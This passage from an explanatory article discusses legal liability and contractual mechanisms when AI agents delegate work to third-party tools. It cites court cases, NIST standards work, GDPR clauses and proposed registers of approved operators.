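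American work has concentrated on technical standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a project about identity and authorisation for software agents, including how to link an agent's actions to the person it acts for. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a wider initiative on agent standards the same month. The identity project focuses on agents inside businesses, where one organisation has more control. It could make it easier to prove who sent a task, but it wouldn't require a company to accept another provider's policy.

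### When courts look past the company in front

Courts have begun to consider harm that passes through more than one company's software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software company whose tools screen candidates for employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, if they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

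The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, the photograph tool might be making the decision if company B's agent simply turns "slow leak" into a refusal. The tool's operator could then struggle to argue that it only supplied an opinion.

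An operator can't easily blame the agent itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they caused the harm or argue that another company was at fault.

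These cases suggest that a court may hold company B or the tool's operator responsible for what its own software did, even without a contract with the injured customer, though none of them concerned one AI agent delegating to another. But that responsibility comes from general law, such as discrimination or data protection law. A court would have no reason to enforce provider A's review rule against company B unless the law already required a review.

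### Is a subagent like a subcontractor?

Businesses have long used contracts to pass duties to subcontractors. AWS may subcontract parts of its consulting work but remains responsible for them. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* require a subcontractor to submit a data handling plan at least 15 days before it stores or processes customer data on its own systems. The plan must cover topics such as storage locations and deletion, and each team member assigned to the work must acknowledge it before seeing the data.

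The insurer could treat company B the same way. The two companies might work together for years, and company B has an address, a bank account and a reputation. The subcontractor is comparable to company B rather than to the agent, because the agent can't own anything or be sued.

It works less well for the photograph tool. Company B's agent chose the tool within two minutes of receiving the file, which leaves no time for a 15-day review. The operator might be a single developer in another country. Even if the agent accepted a contract, enforcing it could cost more than the claim is worth. Many technology contracts also limit damages to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, if company B had paid the operator €40, it could recover at most €40.

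Large providers can pay damages, but they sell on standard terms and have little need to negotiate. For its consulting work, AWS even declares void any terms a customer makes AWS staff sign, apart from reasonable rules on safety and access to buildings. Company B probably couldn't persuade provider B to accept the insurer's conditions, but it can accept them itself. Loyal Agents, a research project that compared providers' consumer terms in April 2026, points out that a company offering an agent can promise its customers more than its model provider promises the company.

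### Contracts that agents can accept

Preparing in advance could partly solve the lack of time. The insurer could publish standard conditions and keep a register of operators that have signed them. Company B's agent would check the register, which takes less than a second, before sending a photograph anywhere. The directories that OpenAI and Anthropic run already work a little like this, except that each company sets the rules for its own products. With an industry register, an operator could sign once for many insurers.

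An operator that isn't yet on the register could accept the conditions automatically. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Article 28 of the GDPR allows contracts in electronic form. The European Commission's standard clauses for controllers and processors include an optional "docking clause", which lets another company join an existing contract if all the parties agree. The parties could agree in advance to admit any operator that meets certain criteria.

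Automatic acceptance creates a promise, but it doesn't show that the operator can keep it. Anyone could set up a company, accept the insurer's conditions and disappear after misusing the photographs. For a register to be useful, whoever runs it would therefore have to check who its members are, remove those that break the rules and perhaps require insurance. Those checks cost money and would favour large suppliers over small ones.

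The register would also have to include the operators' own suppliers. Otherwise the insurer could approve the photograph tool on Monday, and the tool's operator could switch to an unknown provider on Tuesday. Under a general GDPR authorisation, the operator would have to announce the change and leave time for objections. If company B's agent finds a better tool while working on a claim, it would have to use an approved one or wait for a person to approve the new one.
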